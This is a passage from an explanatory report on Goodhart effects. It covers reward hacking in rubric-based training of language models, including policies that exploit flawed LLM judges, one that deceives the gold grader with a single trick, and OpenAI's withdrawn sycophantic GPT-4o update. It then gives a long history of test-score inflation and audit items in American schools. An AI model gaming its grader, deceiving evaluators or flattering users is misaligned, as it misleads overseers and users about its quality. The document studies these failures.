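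The practical benefit was modest. Across three policy sizes in the medical set-up with the weak grader, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the peak of the grader's own score. The measure also can't show whether the rubric's criteria are the right ones, because it tracks whether a policy has learned to meet them.

### When the decline begins

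The gold score fell more steeply for a different policy trained against the same weak grader, GPT-4o-mini. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical and science rubrics, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold grader. In medicine, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%. In science, the gold score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

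Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in the gold grader would shift its whole curve up or down, but could not make it fall while the training grader's curve rose. Errors in the gold grader that change along with the policy could still produce that result. Their remedy is to leave out randomly chosen criteria at each training step, so that no single criterion reliably earns the policy a reward. With 30% to 50% of the criteria left out, the science score ended near 53% instead of 46%. The peak hardly changed, so the method reduced the decline but did not prevent it.

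When the decline starts depends on the task as well as the grader. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gave an LLM judge a known flaw by adding a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise. It used the judge's score without the bonus to measure quality. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight set-ups, starting between step 68 and step 478.

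The policy began exploiting the bonus for certain words at step 116 when learning to follow instructions, but not until step 460 when learning to answer health questions. During the first 60 steps, those words had appeared slightly more often in good answers to the instructions and less often in good answers to the health questions. Across the six runs, the policy tended to exploit a feature sooner if it initially correlated with good answers, because training reinforced the two together. In the other two set-ups, the policy never exploited the bonus, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the rarity of the feature. A bonus for a very rare feature also has almost no effect on an agreement score measured before training, whether or not the policy eventually finds it.

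### What the rubric leaves out

Checking each criterion more accurately does not help measure a quality that no criterion mentions. If a medical rubric covers only the right drug, the right dose and plain wording, an answer that meets all three criteria but also invents a dangerous side effect gets full marks. Two graders can agree on every criterion and both miss the invented side effect.

Mahmoud and colleagues found signs of this in the medical run with the strong grader. They asked the three panel models to compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. When the judges used the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged the answers without the rubrics, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained model got worse:

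| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics' weighting plausibly explains this. About 90% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing, and less than 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or other unwanted content. After training, the model satisfied 42.5% of the criteria for including something, up from 27.6%, while its success on the criteria for avoiding something fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers nearly tripled in length and contained more false claims, mostly because they made more claims. The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with satisfying more of the criteria for including something.

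These results don't establish that the original model was better. No person compared the answers, and the instructions for judging without a rubric were not neutral, since they told the judges to count false claims and to mark a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. The results do show that the same three models can reverse their preference when the instructions change, and that agreement on the rubric's criteria doesn't predict this reversal.

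The conflict was weaker on HealthBench, whose rubrics devote 22.5% of their weight to avoiding unwanted content. When rated overall without the rubrics, the trained model scored only 0.24 points below the original. The prompts were also different, so the rubrics' better balance may not be the reason. Incomplete rubrics don't necessarily ruin training. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which policies trained with them got worse only gradually, whereas reversing the rubrics' criteria cut the score from 23.4 to 2.9.

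A more accurate grader still helped. In judgments made without the rubrics, replacing the weak grader with the strong one reduced the drop in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

### When the gold grader is fooled too

A rising gold score does not guarantee rising quality. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* found that policies can learn to deceive LLM judges. It also tracked the policies' scores from the gold grader, GPT-OSS-120B, throughout training. When the judges used for training did not reason before scoring, the gold scores rose and then fell, whether the judge had 1.7 billion or 14 billion parameters. Larger judges generally delayed the decline and led to a higher peak. A penalty for drift did not prevent the decline.

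Two of the judges that reasoned were trained from the same four-billion-parameter model, one on the gold grader's written reasoning and the other only on its scores. They agreed with the gold grader almost equally, scoring 85.9 and 85.1 on Krippendorff's alpha (multiplied by 100), a measure similar to kappa that also works for rating scales.

Policies trained with the judge that had learned only from scores scored poorly with the gold grader. With the other judge, the gold score kept climbing, slowly at first and then much faster after 700 to 1,000 steps. The researchers inspected 100 answers from one of these policies, and all of them used the same trick to deceive the gold grader. Neither judge had produced a good policy, despite the rising gold scores from the second. A judge that learns to reason like the gold grader may also learn its weaknesses, in which case a policy that exploits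 the judge will also exploit the gold grader.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A similar failure reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

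The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One change added a reinforcement learning reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

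Before release, the new version generally did well on fixed sets of test questions, and the small number of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. But OpenAI measured such comparisons partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the new reward signal used. If users rewarded agreeable answers during training, they would probably reward them in the live test too.

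None of the pre-release evaluations specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update, completing the rollout on April 25. On the night of April 27 it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

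This account comes from OpenAI itself, which calls its explanation of the causes an early assessment. It published no experiment that isolates the effect of the new reward signal, so how much the signal contributed to the problem remains uncertain. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and would block future releases over behavioural problems even when the user comparisons look good.

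## What did schools find when test scores became targets?

American schools had the same problem decades before anyone trained a language model against a grader. During the 1980s, many states and districts began using test scores to judge teachers and schools, not just to monitor students. Scores rose, but when researchers gave students other tests of the same subjects, they often found smaller gains, and sometimes none.

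The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 attached stakes to test scores nationwide. According to *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025), each state had to set rising targets for the share of students who reached proficiency, ending at 100% in 2014. Schools that kept missing the targets faced penalties that could end in closure or a state takeover.

The social scientist Donald Campbell had described the danger in 1979. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) starts from Campbell's law, which has two parts. The more people rely on a number to make social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it monitors. Goodhart's observation covers the first part. Under the second, teaching itself can get worse, even if everyone has stopped believing the scores. Accountability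 can have a strongly positive net effect despite these distortions, so Koretz and Béguin don't conclude that schools should give it up.

### Why a sound test can mislead once it counts

A test is a small sample of a subject. Third-grade mathematics includes far more skills, and more ways of asking about each, than one test can cover. When little depends on the result, this incomplete coverage mostly adds random error. Students who do well on the tested topics usually do well on the others too, so a representative sample is enough to estimate how well they know the subject.

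Neal (2013), in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, argues that teachers can exploit the same features that make such a test reliable. To compare this year's fifth-graders with last year's, developers need some questions whose difficulty they already know because other students have answered them. Many tests repeat at least 20% of the previous year's questions, and a standard textbook advises developers to make the repeated set a miniature version of the whole test. This improves the comparison between years, but it also makes last year's test an excellent study guide. Developers also try out new questions and keep those with good statistical properties, which encourages them to write more questions in the same style.

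The repeated questions are also used to set the scale. If students do better on them than last year's students did, the usual method counts the whole difference as learning. Koretz and Béguin point out that when teachers have prepared students for those questions, or for similar ones, the method moves the scale upward by an unknown amount. The method is meant to keep scores comparable from year to year, but in this case it hides the inflation.

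A trial run before the stakes take effect can't detect any of this, because nobody has a reason yet to study the test's recurring patterns. Ho and Polikoff credit earlier work by Daniel Koretz and Laura Hamilton with showing that validity evidence gathered when stakes are low is inadequate for accountability.

### What the score rewards and what people want to know

Koretz, Daniel McCaffrey and Hamilton developed a way to describe the problem precisely, which Koretz and Béguin set out. They divide performance into elements, a deliberately vague term for anything that affects either the score or the conclusions people draw from it. Solving a linear equation is an element, and so is being comfortable with multiple-choice questions. If the score ζ is some function of the elements π₁, π₂ and so on, the effective test weight of element i is

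λᵢ = ∂ζ / ∂πᵢ

This partial derivative is the rate at which the score rises when a student improves on that element alone.

The target of inference is whatever people want the score to tell them about, such as a child's grasp of third-grade mathematics. Each element also has an inference weight, which is its importance to that target. The two kinds of weight divide the elements into three sets:

| Elements | Test weight | Inference weight | Example |
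|---|---|---|---|
| Tested and relevant | Above zero | Above zero | Solving the kinds of equation on the test |
| Relevant but untested | Zero | Above zero | A topic in the curriculum that the test omits |
| Tested but irrelevant | Above zero | Zero | Skill at eliminating wrong options |

A test may give too much or too little weight to the elements it includes. One state test gave coordinate geometry far more weight than the state's standards justified, because its writers kept using graphs in algebra questions. Tests also usually omit a very large number of elements. Even a test that includes every official standard can leave out most of the relevant elements, since each standard allows many kinds of question.

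Koretz and Béguin say that inference weights are too vague to formalize easily. But suppose that each element did have a numerical inference weight wᵢ, that the score were a simple weighted sum, and that each set of weights added up to 1. Then

inflation = Σ (λᵢ − wᵢ) × Δπᵢ

where Δπᵢ is the improvement on element i. If students improve equally on everything, the sum is zero however badly the weights match. Inflation appears when the improvement goes mainly to elements that the test overweights.

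For example, a test might cover two of a subject's four equally important topics. If students gain four points on every topic, the score and their average mastery both rise by four. If teachers instead shift time towards the tested topics, students might gain ten points on each of those and lose two on each of the others. Average mastery still rises by four, but the score rises by ten.

### Reallocation and coaching

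The teachers in this example moved time and other resources towards the material that the test samples, which is called reallocation. The students learned more about the two tested topics, but it is a mistake to treat their gains as evidence about the whole subject. Reallocation doesn't inflate scores if the neglected material matters little to the target.

Coaching means concentrating on details of the test that don't matter to the target. Koretz and Béguin found an example in a preparation book for the Massachusetts tenth-grade test. Questions about the Pythagorean theorem generally had whole-number answers, so the book advised students to memorize the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13 and their multiples. A student who has done so can see a right triangle with short sides of 6 and 8 and write 10 for the longest side without squaring anything, but may have no idea what to do with sides of 4 and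 5. Unlike reallocation, which makes only the total score misleading, coaching makes the score misleading even for the topic that was coached.

Some coaching teaches real content. The same book taught that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third, because that rule often came up on the test. The rule is true, but it is too small a part of geometry to deserve special attention. Koretz and Béguin acknowledge that the line between reallocation and coaching can be unclear in such cases.

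Education researcher Lorrie Shepard gives other examples in *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*. On one third-grade test, students had to circle one-third of three ice cream cones. The district's practice materials used the same question with three umbrellas. Many students who have practised only this version can't circle two-thirds of nine sticks. Shepard also describes a randomized experiment in which students learned to translate either Roman numerals into Arabic ones or the reverse. Those tested in the opposite direction scored 35 to 50 percentile points lower.

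Scoring rules can have the same effect as questions. Koretz and Béguin quote a teacher on how a rubric shaped lessons: "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't." The policies that Mahmoud and colleagues trained on medical rubrics became similarly unbalanced, more complete but less accurate.

### Why related skills come apart

Before a test has stakes, students who are good at fractions also tend to be good at geometry, so a test of one predicts skill in the other well. Shepard compares this to height and weight, which are highly correlated among people, even though measuring someone's height wouldn't show whether a diet was working.

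A correlation between two skills describes how students differ from one another, and doesn't show what happens when a teacher works on only one of the skills. Suppose a year of drilling raises every student's fractions score by ten points and leaves geometry unchanged. The correlation stays the same, but the gain in fractions doesn't indicate any gain in geometry. In real schools, drilling helps some students more than others, so the correlation may also weaken. But even a high correlation after the test becomes high-stakes doesn't rule out score inflation, so researchers have to compare the gains.

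### A district's old test, four years later

Researchers usually check scores with an audit test, a separate, lower-stakes test of a similar subject. *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) used an unusually suitable one. A large, high-poverty urban district had used a commercial multiple-choice test, called Test C in the paper, until spring 1986, then switched to a similar test, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 third-graders in 36 of the district's schools.

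The results are in grade equivalents, where each 0.1 represents one month of a ten-month school year. A third-grader at the national median in spring scores 3.7.

| Mathematics test | Median school's score |
|---|---|
| Test C in 1986, its last year of official use | 4.25 |
| Test B in 1987, its first year | 3.7 |
| Test B in 1990 | 4.3 |
| Test C in 1990, scored as in 1986 | 3.83 |
| Test C in 1990, compared with a more recent national sample | 3.7 |

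Performance on the old test had fallen by about four months since 1986, although the official scores alone made it seem that the district had done poorly on a new test and then improved by six months in three years. The last row gives the fairest comparison with Test B because the two tests' national samples there date from about the same time. In that row, the median school was six months worse on Test C than on Test B. It had scored 3.7 on Test B when that test was new, and it scored the same on Test C after that test had become unfamiliar.

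Some schools had much larger gaps. One scored more than three years lower on Test C than on Test B, and five of the 36 scored at least a year lower. Only five did better on Test C, by about three months at most.

Koretz and colleagues tested whether students had tried less hard on a test that didn't count. A few weeks after the official test, they gave about 135 students a parallel form of Test B, with different questions of the same kind. The median scores came within one month of the official ones. Less effort should have lowered the scores, but extra practice could have hidden the drop, and the researchers say they couldn't separate the two effects. Changes in the student population don't explain the decline, because the ethnic make-up of the schools had barely changed on average.

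The two tests may also have covered different mathematics, so the researchers wrote a test that matched the content of Test B but used other formats, including open-ended questions. They gave it to students in two other districts to measure how difficult the new formats themselves were, and adjusted the scores for that difficulty. Students in the original district still scored seven months lower on the new test than on Test B, a difference of 15 percentile points.

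The study found inflation mainly in mathematics, and the results for reading were less consistent. Students did three months worse in reading on the specially written test, but the median student had the same grade equivalent on Test B and Test C. Official reading scores had risen by only one month since 1987, so there was little gain to question.

### Kentucky, Texas and Chicago

Later studies used the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) as the audit. NAEP is a federal test given to samples of students, with no direct consequences for them or their teachers. Brian Jacob's *High Stakes in Chicago* (Education Next) reports that Kentucky and Texas both made substantially larger gains on their own tests than on NAEP. Shepard notes that Texas also improved on NAEP, though more slowly than on its own test, so some of its progress was real.

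Ho and Polikoff describe a Texas study that followed students into adulthood. In high schools at risk of a low rating, the pressure raised test scores, and the students were later more likely to finish college and earned more at age 25. In higher-performing schools the effect was negative, which the researchers attributed to schools reclassifying weak students into groups exempt from the test.

From the mid-1990s, Chicago students in grades 3, 6 and 8 had to reach a minimum score on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills to move up a grade. Schools where fewer than 15% of students reached national norms in reading went on probation, and their staff could lose their jobs. Jacob used earlier trends and students' backgrounds to predict what scores would have been without the policy. By 2000, actual scores were about 0.3 standard deviations above the prediction in mathematics and 0.2 above it in reading.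 Scores in comparable Midwestern cities stayed roughly flat.

Chicago's students also took a state test, which had no such consequences. Their scores on it began catching up with those of other urban districts before the policy started, and in grades 3 and 6 they did not catch up any faster afterwards. Chicago improved by similar amounts on the two tests over the whole decade, but relative to earlier trends, the policy had a large effect on the high-stakes test and little or none on the state test.

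Jacob thinks the data don't necessarily support either reading. The high-stakes test emphasized computation, while the state test put more weight on problem-solving. Students probably tried harder on the test that could decide whether they repeated a year, and may have tried less on the one that had become irrelevant. Different trends could then appear even if all the learning was general.

He therefore looked at individual questions on the high-stakes test. The share of correct answers rose by 7.1 percentage points for number concepts and 6.8 for computation, but by only 4.3 for problem-solving. That fits reallocation, since number concepts and computation carried considerable weight on the test and may have been easier to teach. In reading, the share rose by about five points on every type of question. More students also answered every question, but guessing could explain only a small part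 of the improvement.

Jacob also disputes Koretz's argument that improvement on a test's sample of questions matters only if it shows greater mastery of the wider subject. Jacob replies that children who learn to add fractions have gained something, even if they do no better on another test. That is a good reason to value the learning, but it doesn't justify using the size of the score gain to estimate how much mathematics students have learned.

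### State scores and the national assessment

New York had one of the widest gaps between gains on the state test and gains on NAEP. Between 2005 and 2009, average scores on its grade 8 mathematics test rose by more than half a standard deviation, while its NAEP scores rose by less than 0.1. Ho and Polikoff also summarize two comparisons across several states, with all gains given below in standard deviations.

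| Comparison | Gain on state test | Gain on NAEP | NAEP gain as a share of state gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, grade 8 mathematics, 2005–2009 | Over 0.5 | Under 0.1 | Under 20% |
| 26 states, 2003–2005 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 25% |
| Four states, mathematics, per year, 1992–2003 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 56% |
| Four states, reading, per year, 1992–2003 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 33% |

The part of each state-test gain that doesn't appear on NAEP is not necessarily inflation. But a fixed difference in difficulty can't explain diverging trends, so something must change on only one test. Drilling students on the kinds of questions that often appear on the state test would cause the trends to diverge, and so would cheating. Ho and Polikoff point out that weaker students might also start skipping the state test, or students might begin to take it more seriously. Teachers might bring their lessons closer to the state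 curriculum, which NAEP doesn't follow exactly. Whether this last change counts as inflation depends on whether the target is the state's curriculum or mathematics in general.

Soon after No Child Left Behind became law, the board that oversees NAEP asked a panel how to use the national test as a check on state test results. The panel concluded that any growth on NAEP should be enough to confirm growth on a state test, because differences in format, difficulty and other factors could make gains on the two tests differ. By this rule, a NAEP gain of 0.01 would confirm a state gain of 0.5.

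Koretz and Béguin reply that the panel confused the design of the state test with what people want to infer from its scores, which usually doesn't depend on the format of the questions. If students improve only when questions come in the state's format, that is evidence against the state's gains. The panel was right that the two gains need not be equal, but a rule that ignores their size can detect only the most extreme inflation.

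NAEP results have also shown that accountability can produce real learning. Ho and Polikoff cite two studies that compared states newly subject to accountability pressure with states that already had similar policies. Both found gains of around a quarter of a standard deviation in elementary mathematics on NAEP, while the effects in some other grades and subjects were close to zero. Ho and Polikoff conclude that school accountability often raises average achievement. The National Research Council was less positive in 2011, finding that effects on low-stakes tests were generally small and, for a number of programs, effectively zero. Ho and Polikoff attribute the difference partly to newer studies and partly to disagreement over what counts as small, since they consider an effect of 0.2 standard deviations substantial.

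Koretz partly agrees. Answering a critic in Education Next's *A Realistic Perspective on High-Stakes Testing*, he describes better mathematics performance as the only large benefit of test-based accountability, and score inflation as common and often very large. A school can have real and inflated gains at the same time, so an audit has to estimate the size of each.

### Stakes or lax security?

Richard Phelps, the most persistent critic of this research, accepts that scores became inflated but disputes the cause. In *The Source of Lake Wobegon [updated]* (Phelps, 2010), he revisits the episode that first drew public attention to the problem. In 1987 John Cannell, a West Virginia physician, reported that elementary students in every state were scoring above the national average. People called this the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children are above average.

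Phelps points out that nearly all the tests in Cannell's data had no formal consequences for students, teachers or schools. Districts bought them from publishers and ran them themselves. Staff could often see the questions beforehand, and some districts used the same version year after year. Phelps therefore blames dishonest educators and lax security. He argues that sealed papers, outside monitors and fresh questions usually protect tests with real stakes.

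Phelps's own analysis gives this explanation little support. He measured inflation in 20 states by how far their scores exceeded the national median, after subtracting each state's lead or deficit on NAEP. States that also ran a high-stakes test had about 6.5 percentage points less inflation, though the result was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.085). Tighter security was associated with very slightly more inflation, but that result could easily be chance (p = 0.61). The strongest predictor was a low NAEP score, but some of that relationship comes from subtracting NAEP scores to calculate inflation. He acknowledges that the analysis is not a good test of the security explanation, because states could choose which of their tests to describe in the security survey.

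Phelps has stronger objections to the 1991 study. Koretz and colleagues say that people perceived the district's testing program as high-stakes but don't specify the consequences. They name neither the district nor the tests, so nobody can repeat the work. Phelps also asks why students should do equally well on two tests that different companies wrote, four years apart, when curricula change. He finds it odd that, if the official test had stakes, students did just as well on a parallel form that had none.

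The study's design addresses some of these points. The researchers had promised the district confidentiality, and another district withdrew weeks before testing because of the political risk. Different content can't easily explain the seven-month gap on the specially written test, which matched the content of Test B. Results on the parallel form also count against cheating as the main cause, because scores should have dropped on the researchers' own questions if teachers had leaked the answers or corrected students' papers. But that check involved few students, and the missing information about the stakes remains a weakness.

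The case that high stakes inflate test scores no longer depends on the 1991 study. Phelps counts only three sources of evidence for it: Cannell's reports, score patterns in a federal program for poor students, and that study. He leaves out the comparisons in Kentucky, Texas and Chicago. In Chicago, scores rose sharply when explicit consequences took effect.

Phelps also cites research showing that coaching courses raise scores on the SAT, a college entrance test, by only 0.09 standard deviations in the verbal section and 0.16 in mathematics. According to a review he quotes, much larger gains would take nearly as much time as full-time schooling. Schools have that much time, and Shepard reports that test preparation dominated teaching from September to March in some of them.

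Stakes and security are compatible explanations for inflated scores, since stakes give people a motive to cheat and lax security gives them the opportunity. Ho and Polikoff cite a study that used unusual score patterns to estimate that about 5% of Chicago teachers had probably cheated on the high-stakes test. Cannell's data also raise a concern about audits, because if publicity alone was enough to inflate scores in the 1980s, an audit test can become a target without any formal consequences.

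The remaining dispute is largely about what a test score should be used to infer. Phelps doubts that parents care about mathematics in the broadest sense, and thinks they want their children to learn one coherent curriculum well. If so, results on a test of that curriculum don't need to be confirmed by a test of another. But this argument justifies reallocation only when the test covers the whole curriculum, and it doesn't justify coaching, which leaves students unable to answer a differently worded question about the same material.

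### The limits of a separate audit test

Even researchers who rely on audit tests regard them as imperfect. Koretz and Béguin point out that suitable tests are often unavailable, and that NAEP covers only three grades and doesn't run every year. Even when a second test exists, people can disagree about whether its content is close enough to the target.

The two tests also rarely share a scale. Researchers usually convert both gains into standard deviations, but a standard deviation on one test may not represent the same amount of learning as on the other. Students may try less hard when they know a test doesn't count. Low effort affects trends less than it affects comparisons within a single year, but it still distorts a trend if effort changes over time, as may have happened in Chicago.

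Sampling can also distort the comparison between the two tests. Schools may exclude different students from each test, and the exclusions may change over time. If only some schools take the audit, the sample can shift from year to year, by accident or on purpose. A state could then appear to have inflated its scores, or to have avoided inflation, because different children took the test.

An audit test must also carry low stakes for the people it checks. Shepard reported that some people already considered NAEP a high-stakes test in states such as Texas, and she warned that formally using it as a federal monitor would raise its stakes further. To protect the measurement of progress, Neal would use a separate test to evaluate teachers. The test of progress would stay stable from year to year and carry no stakes, while the other would have unpredictable questions and rank students only to judge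 how well their teachers had done. Koretz and Béguin would instead put audit questions inside the high-stakes test, so that the same students answer them on the same day.

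## How can audit questions inside a test detect inflated scores?

A self-monitoring assessment is a high-stakes test that contains its own check for score inflation. Koretz and Béguin proposed it as an alternative to a separate audit test. The developer places audit items among the ordinary questions. These items cover the same subject but avoid the patterns that teachers can learn from past papers. If students do much better on the ordinary questions than on the audit items, or if the gap widens from year to year, some of their gains may come from test preparation.

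Putting audit questions inside the test largely avoids the effort and sampling problems of a separate test. The method is meant to detect inflation from coaching and reallocation. It would not reveal that a school had kept its weakest students away from the test, because their absence would raise scores on both the audit questions and the regular ones.

### Two ways to avoid a predictable pattern

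A content audit item tests relevant material that the ordinary questions usually omit. For example, a state's standards might require students to rotate, move and enlarge shapes on a grid, while its test covers only rotations. A question about enlarging a shape would be a content audit item. Students whose teachers had taught only rotations would do badly on it.

A style audit item tests the same material in an unfamiliar form. To catch students who have only memorized the usual Pythagorean ratios, an audit item could give students a calculator and a right triangle with short sides of 4 and 5, whose longest side is √41, or about 6.4. Koretz and Béguin give another example. If a test writer always graphs straight lines that slope upwards and cross the vertical axis above zero, a line that slopes downwards would be a style audit item.

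There is some evidence that a question's style affects its difficulty even when its content doesn't change. Koretz and Béguin cite a study of mathematics questions from the GRE, a graduate admissions test. Questions that matched others in both content and style were generally easier than those that matched only in content. Those that matched only in style were harder still, possibly because the familiar appearance distracted people from what the question asked.

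To write audit items, a developer first has to decide what the scores are supposed to show, and then look for patterns in past papers, scoring rubrics and commercial preparation books. The books are especially useful because they show which patterns teachers probably know about. Repetition is easy to spot by comparing several years of papers, but small omissions are harder to find because the developer has to keep in mind everything the test could have asked.

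### Audit items from the first year

The simplest design includes the same audit items every year from the start. In the first year, nobody has had a chance to study the test, so students' answers show how difficult the audit items are relative to the ordinary questions. Developers can then put both on one scale, using a standard formula for the probability that a student answers a question correctly:

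P = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

Here θ is the student's proficiency and β is the question's difficulty. The parameter α measures how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones, and γ is the chance of a lucky guess.

Suppose γ is 0, α is 1, and the average student has a proficiency of 0. The linking questions, which the test repeats each year to keep its scale constant, have a difficulty of 0, and the audit items have a difficulty of 0.5. An average student then answers 50% of the linking questions and 38% of the audit items correctly. A year later, the figures are 62% and 38%. The linking results imply that proficiency rose by 0.5, but the audit results imply no change. No single value of θ fits both, so the developer has evidence of inflation and an estimate of its size.

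Analysts would compare two statistical models, one that holds every question's difficulty constant and another that lets the linking questions become easier. If the second fits clearly better, the linking questions have become easier relative to the audit items.

The drawback is that the developer has to write the audit items before the patterns exist. Much of a test's repetition is unplanned and becomes visible only after several years, and nobody can know in advance which patterns teachers will exploit. Audit items that avoid the wrong patterns will miss the inflation. Teachers can also learn the audit items themselves, because they appear every year. As a precaution, the developer can give them to only a sample of students in the first year, so that they are still new to most students in the second. Koretz and Béguin think audit items suit tests with planned gaps, such as a decision to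 give part of a standard little attention.

Rotating the audit items makes them harder to learn. The developer tries out several sets alongside the first year's test, which puts them all on the same scale, and then uses a different set each year. The sets must differ in their incidental features, or preparing for one would also prepare students for the next. Several varied sets are also more likely than one to include something that teachers have neglected. But the developer still has to write all the sets before seeing how teachers respond.

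### Why later audit items lose the common scale

If developers wait two or three years, they can study the test's patterns, read the preparation books and visit classrooms. They can then write audit items that target the tricks teachers actually use. But by then, coaching may have made the linking questions easier, and developers can't tell by how much.

In the example, suppose the audit items first appear after students have learned to answer 62% of the linking questions, with no change in their real proficiency. The usual method assumes that the linking questions are as difficult as before, so it estimates that proficiency has risen to 0.5. Students answer 38% of the new audit items correctly, which implies a difficulty of 1.0 for students with a proficiency of 0.5, although the true difficulty is 0.5. The method therefore overestimates the difficulty of the audit items by the amount of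 the inflation, and the inflation goes undetected. The audit items would still reveal any later inflation, but inflation is often largest in a test's first few years.

One solution is to include a set of audit items in the test from the start, add a second set after a few years, and use the first set to place the second on the scale. This works only if teachers haven't learned the first set, and two sets take up more of the test.

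Another solution is to give both the linking questions and the new audit items to uncoached students in a different state or country, where the test has no stakes. Their results would show how difficult each set is without coaching. However, schools elsewhere have little reason to take part, and a different curriculum could make some questions unusually easy or hard for their students. The students may also make little effort. Koretz and Béguin mention a high school trial in which most students left the difficult written questions blank. If the outside students skip the audit items, those items will seem harder than they are, and the audit will underestimate inflation.

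| Design | When audit items appear | Common scale? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | First year | Yes | Developers must predict the tricks, and teachers can learn the items |
| Rotating sets | All tried in the first year, then used in turn | Yes | Developers must still predict the tricks |
| Added later | After two or more years | No | Earlier inflation is hidden |
| Combined | First year, with more added later | Yes, if the first set stays uncoached | Takes up more of the test |
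| Outside population | Any time | Yes, if relative difficulty is the same elsewhere | Cost, different curricula and low effort |

### Comparing groups without a common scale

Audit items added later can still show which students or schools have the most inflation. Suppose students in schools with rapidly rising scores answer 80% of the ordinary questions and 55% of the audit items correctly, while students in other schools answer 70% and 55%. The gaps are 25 and 15 percentage points. If the audit items are naturally 5 points harder, inflation is 20 points in the first group and 10 in the second. If they are 12 points harder, inflation is 13 and 3 points. The difference between the groups is 10 points either way, because the same unknown difficulty is subtracted from both gaps.

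This comparison can't reveal inflation that all schools share. It also assumes that, without coaching, the gap in scores between regular and audit items would be the same for both groups, which may not hold for raw percentages. Under the formula above, making a question harder by 0.5 lowers an average student's chance of success by 12 points, from 50% to 38%, but a strong student's by only 6, from 88% to 82%. Groups with different proficiency can therefore have different gaps without any inflation.

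An earlier study in Kentucky used similar logic without specially written audit items. According to Koretz and Béguin, the researchers compared new questions with ones the state had used before, and checked whether the gap in performance was larger in schools with larger score gains. They found no relationship in reading, but in three of four mathematics comparisons they found a modest one, with the new questions relatively harder for students in the high-gain schools. The new questions resembled the old ones, so preparing for the old ones probably helped students with both, which would have narrowed the gap.

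Other researchers have compared predictable questions with less predictable ones. Jennings and Bearak (2014), in *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era*, found that students did better on questions about standards that had made up a larger share of earlier tests. This suggests that teachers concentrated on those standards, although there could be other reasons, such as the standards being easier to teach. Jennings, Bearak and Koretz found that in New York, improvement on predictably tested standards accounted for the narrowing gap in mathematics scores between white students and Black and Hispanic students. Shen found that schools, especially those with disadvantaged students, improved more on questions that were easier to teach to.

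### Three pilots in New York

Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016) reported the first trials of self-monitoring assessments, on New York State's mathematics tests in grades 4, 7 and 8, in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*. State officials had already publicly acknowledged that the scores were misleading, so the researchers were testing whether audit items could detect known inflation.

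| Study | Where the audit items appeared | Audit items per student | Who chose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A separate trial of new questions, with small samples | 6 | The researchers |
| B | The real state test, with large samples | 4 | The researchers |
| C | The real state test, with very large samples | More than in A or B | The state's testing contractor |

Study C was unplanned. In response to concerns about score inflation, the state had lengthened its tests and added questions on standards it had never tested before. The researchers treated these questions as audit items.

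For studies A and B, the researchers listed several years of questions in order under each standard and looked for patterns. They then chose four types of audit item. The first type tested standards that the state had always omitted. The second was based on a slightly broader reading of a narrowly worded standard, and the third changed the usual content or presentation of a standard's questions. The fourth, and most controversial, tested material outside New York's standards that appeared in the national assessment or in Massachusetts's standards. Most of the audit items came from existing tests, and all were multiple-choice.

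For each student, the researchers subtracted the percentage correct on the audit items from the percentage correct on the ordinary questions. They had no results from the first year of the testing program, so they couldn't tell how large this gap would have been without inflation. They therefore compared groups, focusing on students who had scored up to three points below the passing mark the year before. Schools gained most from helping these students pass, and earlier research had found that such students made extra progress on high-stakes tests but not on low-stakes ones.

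Each study used one or more versions of the test, called forms, in each grade. The researchers discarded nearly half of the forms because the gap scores were too noisy to interpret. The remaining 13 gave the following results:

| Grade | Usable forms | Was the gap larger for students just below passing? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | Yes, on all seven |
| 7 | 2 | Yes, on both |
| 8 | 4 | Yes on one form from study B, but not on the other; no clear pattern on the two from study A |

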